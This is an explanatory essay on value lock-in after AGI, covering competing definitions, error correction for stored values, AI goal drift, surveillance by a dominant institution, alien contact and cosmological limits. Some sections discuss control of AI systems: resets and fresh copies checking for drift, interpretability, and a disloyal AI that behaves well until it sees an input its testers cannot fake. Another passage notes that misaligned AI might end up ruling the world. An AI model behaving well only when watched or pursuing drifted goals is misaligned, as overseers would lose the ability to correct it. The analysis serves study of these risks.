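# Whether good values can be locked in for the long term, and what could keep the future good if they cannot

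## What it means for values to be locked in

Value lock-in occurs when the values that guide a civilisation become fixed for a very long time. More exactly, a lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely for some feature of the world, such as who holds power, which religion or ideology prevails, or how a society makes decisions. Philosophers and researchers who study the long-term future care about lock-in because life on Earth could survive for millions of years, and life in space plausibly for trillions.

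No ruler has yet locked in their values for the long term. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies invaded it. Rulers die and their successors disagree with them, foreign powers intervene, and inventions change how people live and what they want. People are now interested in lock-in because new technology, above all artificial intelligence, could remove these sources of change. Some group might then determine the values, good or bad, of everyone who comes after it.

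### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use this definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long study from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. AGI matters to the argument because it could preserve a detailed set of values in exact copies and also act on them, while neither a book nor an heir can do both.

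A dominant institution is a body with uncontested military and economic power over a civilisation. It could be a world government, a single country, an alliance or a company. The older term, "singleton", is broader. Nick Bostrom defined it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and he was willing to apply it even to a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, with no government behind it.

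Value drift is unintended change in the values of a person, institution or AI system over time. A charity that ends up serving its own staff has drifted, and so has an AI system whose goals shift as it learns about the world.

Technological maturity is the point at which a civilisation has invented essentially every important technology. After that point, no new invention can upset the existing order the way the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread.

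### Four definitions and a test case

Writers on lock-in worry about much the same futures but define the term differently, and the differences affect what counts as an example.

In *The precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's long-term potential, Toby Ord describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change". *Value lock-in*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, similarly describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future can no longer be altered.

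In *Value lock-in notes*, the physicist Jess Riedel (2021) wrote that if an AGI singleton rules and its values do not change over time, those values are locked in. The lock-in is global if the singleton's rule extends to all life that originates on Earth.

Riedel's definition with Finnveden and Shulman is based on probability and does not require a single ruler. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty beforehand about how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real chance. Human extinction would count. So would many independent groups leaving for space in different directions, if that made global coordination permanently infeasible. The three are most concerned with *global value lock-in*, before which powerful actors might end up with many different values, and after which they all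 hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They include cases that last millions of years and then end, for instance when a civilisation meets aliens. Lock-in could also happen gradually, as a group grows surer of its values over centuries until it is no longer likely to change its mind.

The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a broader concept. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he looks for effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the future to be.

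These definitions differ on a case that MacAskill describes in general terms, where people with power keep shaping society in a certain way indefinitely, although they could change their views at any time. For example, imagine a council of nine people who do not age and who govern every human settlement. They have established a state religion. Any five of them could vote to abolish it, and nobody could stop them. But all nine are devout and appoint only devout people, so they never do.

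Ord's definition leaves it unclear whether the religion is locked in, because the answer depends on whose options one considers. Change is almost impossible for the billions under the council's rule, but the council could make it in an afternoon. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject the definition for this reason. They add that the problem is worse with artificial rulers, because if someone designs an AI system never to want a certain change, it is hard to say whether that change is among its options.

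Riedel's 2021 definition gives a clearer result, though a narrow one. It depends only on the stability of the council's values, not on its power to vote otherwise. But it requires rule by an AGI, so the nine humans would have to hand power to one before it applied. It also requires a single ruler, so there would be no lock-in if three equally strong councils shared the world, even if all three held the same faith and were equally immovable. That seems wrong, and the 2023 definition avoids the problem by referring to "all powerful actors".

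By that later definition, the council is a plain case of lock-in, provided that other religions, or none, had a real chance before it took power. The definition has a weakness, which its proposers admit, in that it treats a council that chose its faith in one rash evening the same as a council that studied the matter for ten thousand years, remains willing to listen, and is unlikely to hear anything new. Many people would find only the rash council alarming. The probabilities in the definition are also hard to estimate, because they are supposed to be those of a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. No such observer is available, so any claim that something is "very unlikely" to change rests on arguments about mechanisms rather than on a track record.

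Under MacAskill's conditions, it also matters whether the religion makes the future better or worse. If it does, and if the council might easily not have come to power, its rule is persistently path-dependent. The concept also covers cases in which nothing stays fixed. Suppose that either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following ages, yet which country won could still affect how well things go. MacAskill nevertheless calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows. He regards lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no clear line between the two, since no one can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable". That seems right. The 2023 definition is more useful for asking whether values can last, but judging whether it would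 be good if they did requires something like MacAskill's third condition.

### What exactly someone might fix

The council locked in a religion, but people could lock in other kinds of things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give four examples of what an AGI could preserve: reverence for a particular religion, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, democratic decision-making, and a rule to always do what a particular group of humans would have wanted. They do not sort these examples into kinds, but the differences between them matter for the rest of this report.

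Reverence for a religion is an *aim*, something the civilisation is to pursue or honour. A weapons ban is a *limit*, which rules out certain acts and leaves people otherwise free. A permanent bar on interfering with individual freedom, which the three authors imagine a libertarian group might want, would also be a limit. Democratic decision-making is a *procedure*. It fixes how a society may revise its aims but not the aims themselves, and making it permanent is usually called procedural lock-in. The rule about doing what a certain group would have wanted falls between an aim and a procedure. Its content depends on what those people would conclude, but nobody outside the group has a say.

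The same constitution could contain all of these, and the boundaries between them are less firm than they look. MacAskill warns that a world which initially commits only to some minimal moral norms might slide from there into a much more thorough lock-in. A procedure leaves values open only if it could realistically lead to many different outcomes. If everyone who votes under a permanent democratic rule already holds much the same views, and can choose the views of the next generation, the outcome of every future vote may be predictable on the day the rule takes effect. By the 2023 definition, that is global value lock-in, even though no one has written down any values.

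Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could plausibly be good if only a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, could change it. Building one might require some of the same methods as locking in a particular creed.

### Favourable by what standard?

Calling a lock-in favourable means judging it by some moral standard, and standards differ so much that a lock-in that pleased one person might appal another. People disagree even about the present world, as MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). To an opponent of abortion, the present is a catastrophe because there are more than 70 million abortions a year. To a cosmopolitan, it is a catastrophe because millions of children die each year of easily preventable diseases. To most religious believers, it is a catastrophe because most people follow the wrong faith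 or none.

"Favourable" need not therefore be empty or a mere matter of taste. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill points out that "correct" values can be understood in two ways. A moral realist, who believes in facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks, can take the phrase literally. An antirealist can take it to mean the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. Both can sensibly worry that the future will go wrong by their own standards.

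Even once the standard is settled, "better than the alternatives" is a much weaker claim than "near the best possible". MacAskill and Moorhouse quantify the stronger claim. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. They define these values through gambles. If extinction is worth 0 and eutopia is worth 1, an even chance of either is worth 0.5. If one would prefer that gamble to the certainty of some other future, then eutopia is more than twice as good as that future.

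MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example is a "common-sense utopia": a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything harmless to others, with no war and very little animal suffering. This future is at least mostly great by an easygoing liberal standard, but it may be a tiny fraction of what was possible on the total view in population ethics, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who lives. On that view, a galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a civilisation confined to one solar system. Anyone who accepts the low score must also accept some uncomfortable bets. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that, on their view, we should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. A reader who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the scale, or the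 moral views that produce such low scores on it.

Whether a lock-in is desirable depends on the likely alternative as well as on the value of the future it would lead to. Suppose, with invented figures, that a permanent guarantee of basic human rights would lead to a future worth 0.2. The guarantee is clearly favourable if the likely alternative is unrestrained competition worth 0.05, but a mistake if the alternative is an open future with an expected value of 0.3. Two people who agree entirely about morality and about the guarantee could therefore still disagree about whether to lock it in, because they expect different alternatives.

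### How the idea developed

Bostrom's 2005 note, a write-up of remarks from 2002, was mainly about coordination rather than values. He introduced the singleton, a world with one top-level decision-maker, because it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of rivals might not. A singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and could be a democratic world republic as well as a dictatorship. But he noted that it might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind-control technology let it prevent every internal challenge, and that if it went bad, all of civilisation would go bad with it. He thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton.

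By 2020, Ord had classified existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. Riedel's notes of July 2021 addressed the technical question of whether an AGI could keep its values stable. Holden Karnofsky relied on those notes later that year in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument about the importance of this century because he had no in-depth technical report to support it.

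MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought the idea to a general audience. He compared the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of rival philosophies in ancient China, after which ideological change was much harder. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) replies that historians also call that era the Warring States period, so the diversity came with relentless war. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the book conflates two processes, one in which an immortal power takes over the world and forbids change, and one in which competition among many parties gradually selects the fittest values. These call for different remedies, and Hanson feared that a central power strong enough to restrain competition might itself bring about the takeover.

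*AGI and Lock-in*, first published in October 2022, supplied much of the technical argument that Karnofsky had lacked. Forethought's essays of August 2025 moved the discussion from whether lock-in is possible to how much of the future's value is at stake. In those essays, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

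### The rival views

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hold that, with AGI, people could keep almost any values fixed for at least millions of years. They say little about whether anyone will do so, and their claim is compatible with several of the views below.

Others expect *competition to decide*. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers in much this way, even though early farmers were hungrier and sicker. Assadi says that ruling out such a future requires very confident beliefs about world government, international coordination or military defence, but he does not say that it will happen. He calls the result "value erosion" if it permanently and drastically reduces the future's value.

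A more hopeful position is that a good lock-in is achievable. Its supporters can argue that basic human rights, for example, are worth locking in, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking over permanently.

MacAskill would rather keep values open than lock them in. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage from his book in which he says that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values, but that it would be better to remove the risk altogether. More recently, he has called the goal "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards a near-best outcome without knowing in advance what that outcome is.

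The view that *a civilisation whose values keep changing could still stay good* has the smallest literature. The closest idea in the early debate is Karnofsky's "true dynamism", a world that neither locks anything in nor follows a predictable competitive course, perhaps because people have taken measures to preserve diversity and even some randomness. He offers it as a possibility and does not argue that such a world would be good.

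## The case that almost any values could be locked in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would let people fix a wide variety of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how very rapid AI progress would affect society, cites their study as the best extended discussion of lock-in. They claim that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They compare this claim with four other predictions: humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years, Darwinian pressure will turn intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, moral reflection will lead everyone to one higher goal, and the choices of intelligent beings will never become predictable. They think only the last is unlikely. Any of the other three could be the probable outcome even if lock-in is feasible.

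They also attach a large condition, that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. They argue that such an institution could then pursue its aims for millions of years, but they do not try to show that the powers would agree.

The three consider the short lives of past regimes weak evidence against lock-in, since a world government staffed by loyal AI systems would have no invaders or mutinous soldiers to fear. The effect of ageing is less clear. Bryan Caplan, whom they cite, thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, whereas an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Hanson also doubts that immortality matters much, pointing out on Overcoming Bias that firms, cities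 and nations are roughly immortal yet often change their values, as does software. An argument for lock-in therefore has to explain how values would stay the same and how their holders would stay in power, even if rulers did not die.

### Storing values in minds

Writing preserves values badly. We can't tell what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a moral problem raised by a new technology, because they did not record enough of their views. With AGI, people could instead store a mind that answers such questions. One method is whole-brain emulation, a working software copy of a particular human brain, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think might plausibly follow soon after AGI. If emulation isn't available, an AI system could spend years asking an institution's founders how a phrase like "preserving democracy" applies to many difficult cases. It could also use a large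 store of data about the founders to predict what they would have said.

This is why the claim extends to nuanced values as well as slogans, though not to all values. Some people's values include an objection to lock-in itself, and some decision-making procedures cannot stay stable for long. An institution's aims may also conflict. The three imagine an institution that wants to keep power, obey the wishes of some human population, and interfere little with what those people believe. If a new technology led the people to want a different government, the institution would have to sacrifice one of these aims. This suggests that values that leave people free are harder to lock in than values that do not.

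### Copies, repairs and shared failures

A stored mind is a long string of digits, and over a million years some of the digits will flip. Digital error correction can repair them. In the simplest version, an institution keeps several copies, compares them regularly, and overwrites any copy that disagrees with the majority. If damage is random, the chance that it reaches most of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies rises. More complex codes give the same protection with less storage.

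The method also works for computation. Engineers can break a calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps then requires computation proportional to *w* log *w*, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the computation per step.

Reliable long-term storage also looks feasible. Ordinary computer memory has roughly 1.5 errors per hundred billion bits per day. At that rate, storing every bit five times and repairing errors daily would give a petabyte (a million gigabytes) about a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years with every bit intact. Keeping the whole set at five distant sites, to guard against earthquakes and staff mistakes, would bring the total to 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data, but a light one for the minds of a few decision-makers.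 Somebody would still have to supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware.

An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows both the power of this method and its main weakness. Suppose that an institution keeps 21 copies of its founding values. Each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in any year, independently of the others, and at the end of the year the institution restores every copy to the majority version. It loses its values only if at least 11 copies fail in the same year. There are 352,716 ways to pick 11 copies out of 21, so the chance of exactly 11 failures is

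352,716 × 0.01¹¹ × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The chance of twelve or more failures adds less than 1% to this. The yearly chance of losing the majority is therefore about 3 in 10¹⁷, or about one in 30 million over a billion years. Without the repairs, the damage would accumulate, and the institution would have an even chance of losing the majority within about 69 years.

A single event could also corrupt all the copies at once. If that event has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within a billion years is about 63% (1 − 1/e). In any given year, it is about 30 million times more likely than losing the majority of copies by chance. Adding a thousand more copies would not reduce this risk. To bring the risk over a billion years down to 1%, the institution would have to make the shared event a hundred times rarer, and nobody could confirm from experience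 that it had succeeded.

So the argument depends on errors being independent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that error correction assumes this, and that a meteor that hits a computer destroys every bit inside, however the bits are encoded. They propose keeping copies far apart, which works well against meteors and earthquakes but not against a flaw that every copy inherits from the original. The risk also depends on the length of time, since the same shared event would have only a 0.1% chance of causing a loss over a million years.

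Natural disasters can also be shared events. The three cite Ord's estimate that natural causes have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of ending humanity or permanently collapsing civilisation. If that rate held constant, the risk over a million years would again be about 63%. They expect a civilisation of AI systems to face a much lower risk. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for a few years. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy during that time, and they do not need crops. Biological pandemics would not affect them either.

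### Building AI that pursues the values

Preserving a set of values achieves little unless the systems that run the institution act on them. The case for deliberate lock-in therefore assumes a solution to the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. The three define an aligned system as one that is at least as good at furthering the institution's goal as a very capable, highly motivated human, and whose failures are honest accidents. Copies and repairs protect much better against accidents than against a capable system that is looking for weak points.

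The three expect newly designed AI systems to work better than emulations of loyal humans. Even loyal people want some things for themselves, and a thousand copies of one person could come into conflict because each copy would care about its own happiness.

They think lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version of the alignment problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, so nobody would have to control a system far cleverer than its makers. The values would not have to match exactly. A group might prefer to hand power once to an AI system that mostly shares its values, rather than to a long line of human heirs who would each change something. The aligned systems would not have to be efficient either, because a dominant institution could ban cheaper but less trustworthy competitors. It could then take as long as it liked to study how each system works internally.

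The institution gains this last advantage only after it has won. A group still racing its rivals could not use such slow methods, so it might need to solve a harder problem first. If nobody solves alignment in time, the three think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world than ordinary human politics is to continue. They leave open whether those systems could build stable institutions of their own.

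### Checking systems against their originals

An AI system that starts out aligned could still drift, because it must keep learning about the world. Error correction doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, and a correctly running program can still arrive at new goals. Designers could largely avoid the problem if they could keep the system's goals in a separate file that learning never changed. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and an AGI's values might be too. Learning could also change the concepts that goals depend on. For example, a system whose task is to protect people might revise its view of what counts as a person.

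Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore describe checks that could keep an institution stable even if its individual systems sometimes drifted. When a hard question comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no time to drift, tells it what it needs to know, and asks for a ruling. The choice of what to tell the copy could sway the ruling, so the institution starts many copies and gives each one the evidence in a different order. Some copies advise on how to brief the others. The copies then compare their conclusions, since rulings that depend on the order of the evidence show that something has gone wrong.

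Everyday work needs systems with more experience, which the institution could test thoroughly and reset often. Long research projects do not allow frequent resets, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new insight or design. Several near-identical systems could also do the same job, with a majority vote to catch any that had drifted at random. Karnofsky imagines a larger-scale use of resets that he finds scary, in which a virtual world of digital people returns to an earlier state whenever some key feature changes.

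All this requires a way to tell drift from learning, since a better-informed system should sometimes surprise its earlier version. One proposed test is to give the earlier version a fair summary of the later version's reasoning and ask whether the later one has broken a rule that the earlier one never wanted broken. Because a short summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible, the earlier version is meant to object only when it is very sure. If it objects too readily, the institution cannot learn, but if it is too tolerant, slow drift gets through.

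Majority votes have the same weakness as the 21 copies. They remove random drift, but if an argument would persuade any copy, every copy that hears it will vote for the change. The three suggest keeping some supervisors ignorant of such arguments. With good enough tools for reading an AI system's internal workings, a supervisor might be able to tell that its goals had shifted without learning why. This is a sensible precaution, but it assumes the institution knows where in the system to look.

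A disloyal system might also behave well until it saw something that its testers could not fake, such as the factors of a particular very large number. Finding those factors can be practically impossible, but the system could easily check them if they appeared. The three propose supervising a system closely whenever it receives an input of this kind, and using the same tools for reading its workings. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the necessary resources could eventually build highly transparent AGI.

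Resetting and interrogating human minds in this way would raise severe ethical problems, and the same may be true of AI systems if their welfare matters morally. The three mostly set this question aside because they want to know what unscrupulous people could do, as well as what decent people would do, and the unscrupulous might not care about these problems.

### Halting philosophy and technology

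An institution could go further and avoid whatever might change its values. If an argument kept shifting the values of its AI systems, it could train weaker systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the others. It could stop all philosophical inquiry that might lead to drift and, if it had enough power, stop everyone else's too. In the extreme case, it could halt technological and social change so that no situation arose that its founders had not considered.

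Because the institution can refuse to reflect on its values, critics can't refute the argument by showing that some values would not survive reflection. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that even incoherent values could last in this way.

Restricting thought and technology to preserve values has severe drawbacks. An institution that forbids philosophy gives up its best chance of discovering that its founders were wrong. One that freezes technology too early may never leave Earth, where complex life will probably die out within one or two billion years as the Sun changes. It would also give up economic growth and be poorly prepared for any rival that had kept developing technology.

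The option also affects how broad the claim is. The three think all institutions that take philosophy seriously might eventually behave in much the same way, perhaps because there are moral facts to discover. In that case, the claim that almost any values could be locked in would hold only for institutions that refused to pursue certain questions. The three hope that few institutions would be so closed-minded.

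### Holding off rivals

An institution whose values never change can still lose a war. Karnofsky considers competition between societies the source of change that advanced technology is least likely to remove. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman deal with competition by assuming that the institution is already dominant, then ask whether it could stay dominant.

They think it could, because loyal AI systems would do every job that the institution depends on, from running power stations to commanding the army, so strikes and mutinies would not threaten it. Opponents could threaten it only by doing active harm, and it could afford to watch for that, even if it assigned one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough chips to roughly match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $88,000 a year to watch one person constantly. The three cite estimates that the price of computing has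 fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would drop below $15,000 a year within ten years.

They think the institution would need far less surveillance than that. It would have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could destroy or rival it, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might also have to suppress certain ideas or inventions, if its own AI systems were stable only without them. Otherwise people could say and do much as they liked. They could even keep the power to change the institution by voting, because it could prevent a revolution while still allowing elections.

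The main doubt the three raise here is about cybersecurity. A world with many governments and many kinds of software might survive a hack that would bring down a single government running copies of the same systems everywhere. Centralising power removes rivals, but it may also allow one flaw to disable every copy at once, in which case extra copies give no protection.

### How long lock-in could last

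Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their arguments about preserving information and defending a dominant institution solid. They are less sure that AI systems can be given the right goals and keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot show that they have found and excluded every possible source of drift. They seem right to be less sure about AI goals, since that argument depends on systems nobody has built yet, while information theory supports the argument about preserving information.

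They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if aliens did not intervene, but they put more weight on the weaker conclusion that trillion-year stability deserves a probability of at least 20%.

Aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt a lock-in over such periods. They might be stronger than any civilisation from Earth, and a regime could not prevent their arrival even with complete control over its own civilisation. Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that a power which dominated Earth would face alien competition "in roughly a billion years", so the question was not whether it would dominate "forever".

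His figure comes from a model in Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. The model assumes that life must pass several "hard steps" to reach humanity's level, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* then grows as *t*ⁿ, so most advanced life should appear much later than humanity did, around stars that outlast the Sun. The paper explains humanity's early arrival by supposing that some civilisations expand very fast and will soon fill the universe, leaving latecomers no empty space in which to evolve. When fitted to Earth's history and the lack of visible aliens, the model gives an estimate of about 200 million to 2 billion years before humanity's descendants could meet such a civilisation.

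This estimate rests on disputed assumptions. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose an alternative with no hard steps, which would undercut the model's timing. Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, found that the answer depends on how one reasons from one's own existence. Giving more weight to theories on which more observers like us exist makes it almost certain that many expanding civilisations lie within the region of space and time that humanity could ever affect. Treating humans as a random sample of all observers instead gives about 85% confidence that there are none, but this result reverses if one is certain that planets around longer-lived stars can support advanced life.

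Contact with another civilisation would not necessarily end a lock-in. If no civilisation can take territory that another occupies, each could keep its own values within its borders. If conquest is possible, the outcome is hard to predict, though a society that had frozen its technology would be at a disadvantage. Either way, 200 million years of fixed values before contact would count as lock-in.

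A civilisation that avoided or survived such encounters would eventually have its part of the universe to itself, because the expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. According to *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, will be isolated in about 160 billion years. An institution that controlled the whole group by then would never meet outsiders again. The smallest stars will burn for tens of trillions of years, but usable energy will eventually run out, as the second law of thermodynamics predicts, and no institution can survive without it.

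Unknown physics is the remaining limit. The three wrote in 2022 that standard cosmology, to their knowledge, predicted no event that would disrupt the whole universe. Since then, surveys of galaxies and supernovae have suggested that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, may be weakening. Luu, Qiu and Tye fitted one model of this to the data in *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025). In their best fit, expansion stops in about 11 billion years and the universe collapses in about 20 billion. Gialamas used a different model in *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) and found a 93.8% probability that the universe will eventually collapse, but could not say when. That probability depends on the model and its starting assumptions, and the universe does not collapse in the version of the model that fits the data best. A collapse in 20 billion years would make trillion-year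 lock-in impossible, but would not affect the claim about millions of years.

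## Which values would be locked in, and under what conditions

If people can preserve almost any values, which ones last will depend on who can lock them in, and when. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill describes several developments that could let early events shape the rest of history. Each would preserve a different group's values. Some would give people more control over later generations, and others would remove the wars, inventions and mistakes that have disrupted such control in the past.

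### Whose values would last

If one country, company or alliance dominated the world and wanted a permanent constitution, it could train an AGI to enforce the document and put every military and police robot under that AGI's control. It could settle disputes by restarting the original AGI. MacAskill compares this to a US Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. The system would preserve the drafters' values as they stood when the training ended. Unlike American judges, who have often read new meanings into an old text, judges under this constitution could do so only if its drafters had wanted them to.

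A single country could do the same at home, and its constitution would last as long as the country kept its share of world power. Rival powers could also sign an AI-enforced treaty, if each could verify that the other's military systems would obey it. A treaty would preserve whatever the signatories could agree on, and anyone outside the negotiations would have no say. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, such a treaty could bind both sides even if both came to regret it.

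Indefinite lifespans would favour whoever holds power when ageing ends. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close AI imitation of himself, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The copies would probably do more than the long life to keep him in power, since Sandberg's analysis of dictators suggests that rivals are a greater danger to them than ageing, and few of the copies would be rivals. An immortal ruler would also have a selfish reason to care who governs in a thousand years, whereas a mortal one needs an ideological reason.

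People could also pass on their values by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's too. A dictator who had designed every citizen to approve of the regime would not need secret police. In a free society, the values that lasted would be those of ordinary parents and AI developers. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, well-meaning parents could end it just by making their children agree with them. Slave-owning parents in 1750 would presumably have used this power to make their children comfortable with slavery.

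Strong self-modification would let people make their own beliefs and values permanent. A religious zealot could become unable to doubt, and a party loyalist could prove their devotion by making it irrevocable. People who are not extremists might do this too, because their communities might press them to adopt an unshakeable horror of whatever the community condemned. This would preserve the convictions of the most certain people and the orthodoxies of the most demanding groups. MacAskill notes that this is a long-term worry only if those people also hold power for a very long time.

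When power is concentrated in one ruler, much depends on that person's character. The ruler might give up power, or think hard about how to use it. MacAskill thinks such reflection is less likely under a dictatorship, because a dictator never has to defend a moral view against critics. He also thinks the people who become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. An elected world government would probably start with better values, but it would also face no pressure from foreign competitors.

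Defence dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory is much easier than taking it, could preserve values without a single ruler. Each group would keep the territory it held at the start, so a mixture of values would last, in proportion to how much territory the groups with those values held. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found new weapons. The advantage would be permanent only if it lasted until technological maturity, when no new weapons remain to be found.

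### The first allocation of space

Star systems may be the easiest territory to hold. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an attack across such distances would take a lot of resources and bring little gain, because trade and communication between stars are so slow. Defenders could also surround their system with a cloud of dust, which would destroy a ship arriving at close to the speed of light. MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard analysis, and in popular fiction the attacker tends to win. But if they are right that defense is easier, the first owners of a star system could keep it indefinitely.

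The race to claim stars could begin soon after explosive growth in AI and industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. That is enough probes for every galaxy humanity could reach, and each could carry the machinery to build an industry on arrival. The energy required is roughly what sunlight brings to Earth in a thousand years, so whoever launched the probes would first need a large industry in space. A country that seized the solar system's resources early could therefore gain a huge advantage in claiming everything beyond it.

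The rule for dividing up the stars would determine whose values benefit. MacAskill points out that "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. A more principled procedure would depend on its designers' judgement, and their mistakes could last as long as the stars. For example, they might give every living person an equal share because it seems fair, leaving nothing for people or digital minds created later. Owners could trade or give away star systems afterwards, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

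### Deliberate lock-in and stability by default

People have often tried to make their values permanent. MacAskill gives two examples. In the Albigensian Crusade, the forces of Pope Innocent III killed about 200,000 Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect that had vanished from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. These examples are good evidence that rulers would try again if they had better tools. The English case also shows why such efforts used to fail, since Mary could not choose her successor's beliefs.

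Less ambitious people might also build very stable institutions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AGI to speed up the social and technological changes that lead to wars, so a single year could contain as much turmoil as many years do now. People who only wanted to live out their natural lives in safety might need a government that could withstand that turmoil. Once they had set up central enforcement of international agreements and constant checks on essential AI systems, making the arrangement last many times longer might take few extra resources.

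Values could also become stable without anyone trying to lock them in. The three authors think this might happen if four conditions held at once: technological maturity, human immortality, a cheap and reliable way to align AI systems with any goal, and AI systems that are equally good at gaining power whatever their final goals are. Inventions and new generations would then stop changing people's values, and no set of values would have a competitive advantage. The fourth condition is especially doubtful, since it assumes that good values never put their holders at a competitive disadvantage.

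Judging from the mechanisms, default stability would tend to preserve whatever mixture of values the powerful happened to hold when the last condition was met, whereas deliberate lock-in would preserve values that somebody chose. The difference matters for prevention because a ban on AI-enforced constitutions would stop some deliberate attempts but would not prevent unplanned stability.

Inherited wealth could have a similar effect. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would remove a natural check on inequality. At present, extra tools add little without more workers to use them, so as the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise. Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, and nearly all income would go to their owners. Without a strongly progressive global tax on capital, or shocks such as wars, nearly everything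 would eventually belong to those among the richest people at the transition, or their heirs, who saved most and invested for the long run.

The starting point would already be very unequal. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Wealth gives its owners influence over the future only if governments let them keep it and spend it as they like, so Trammell's argument is mainly about ownership and only indirectly about values.

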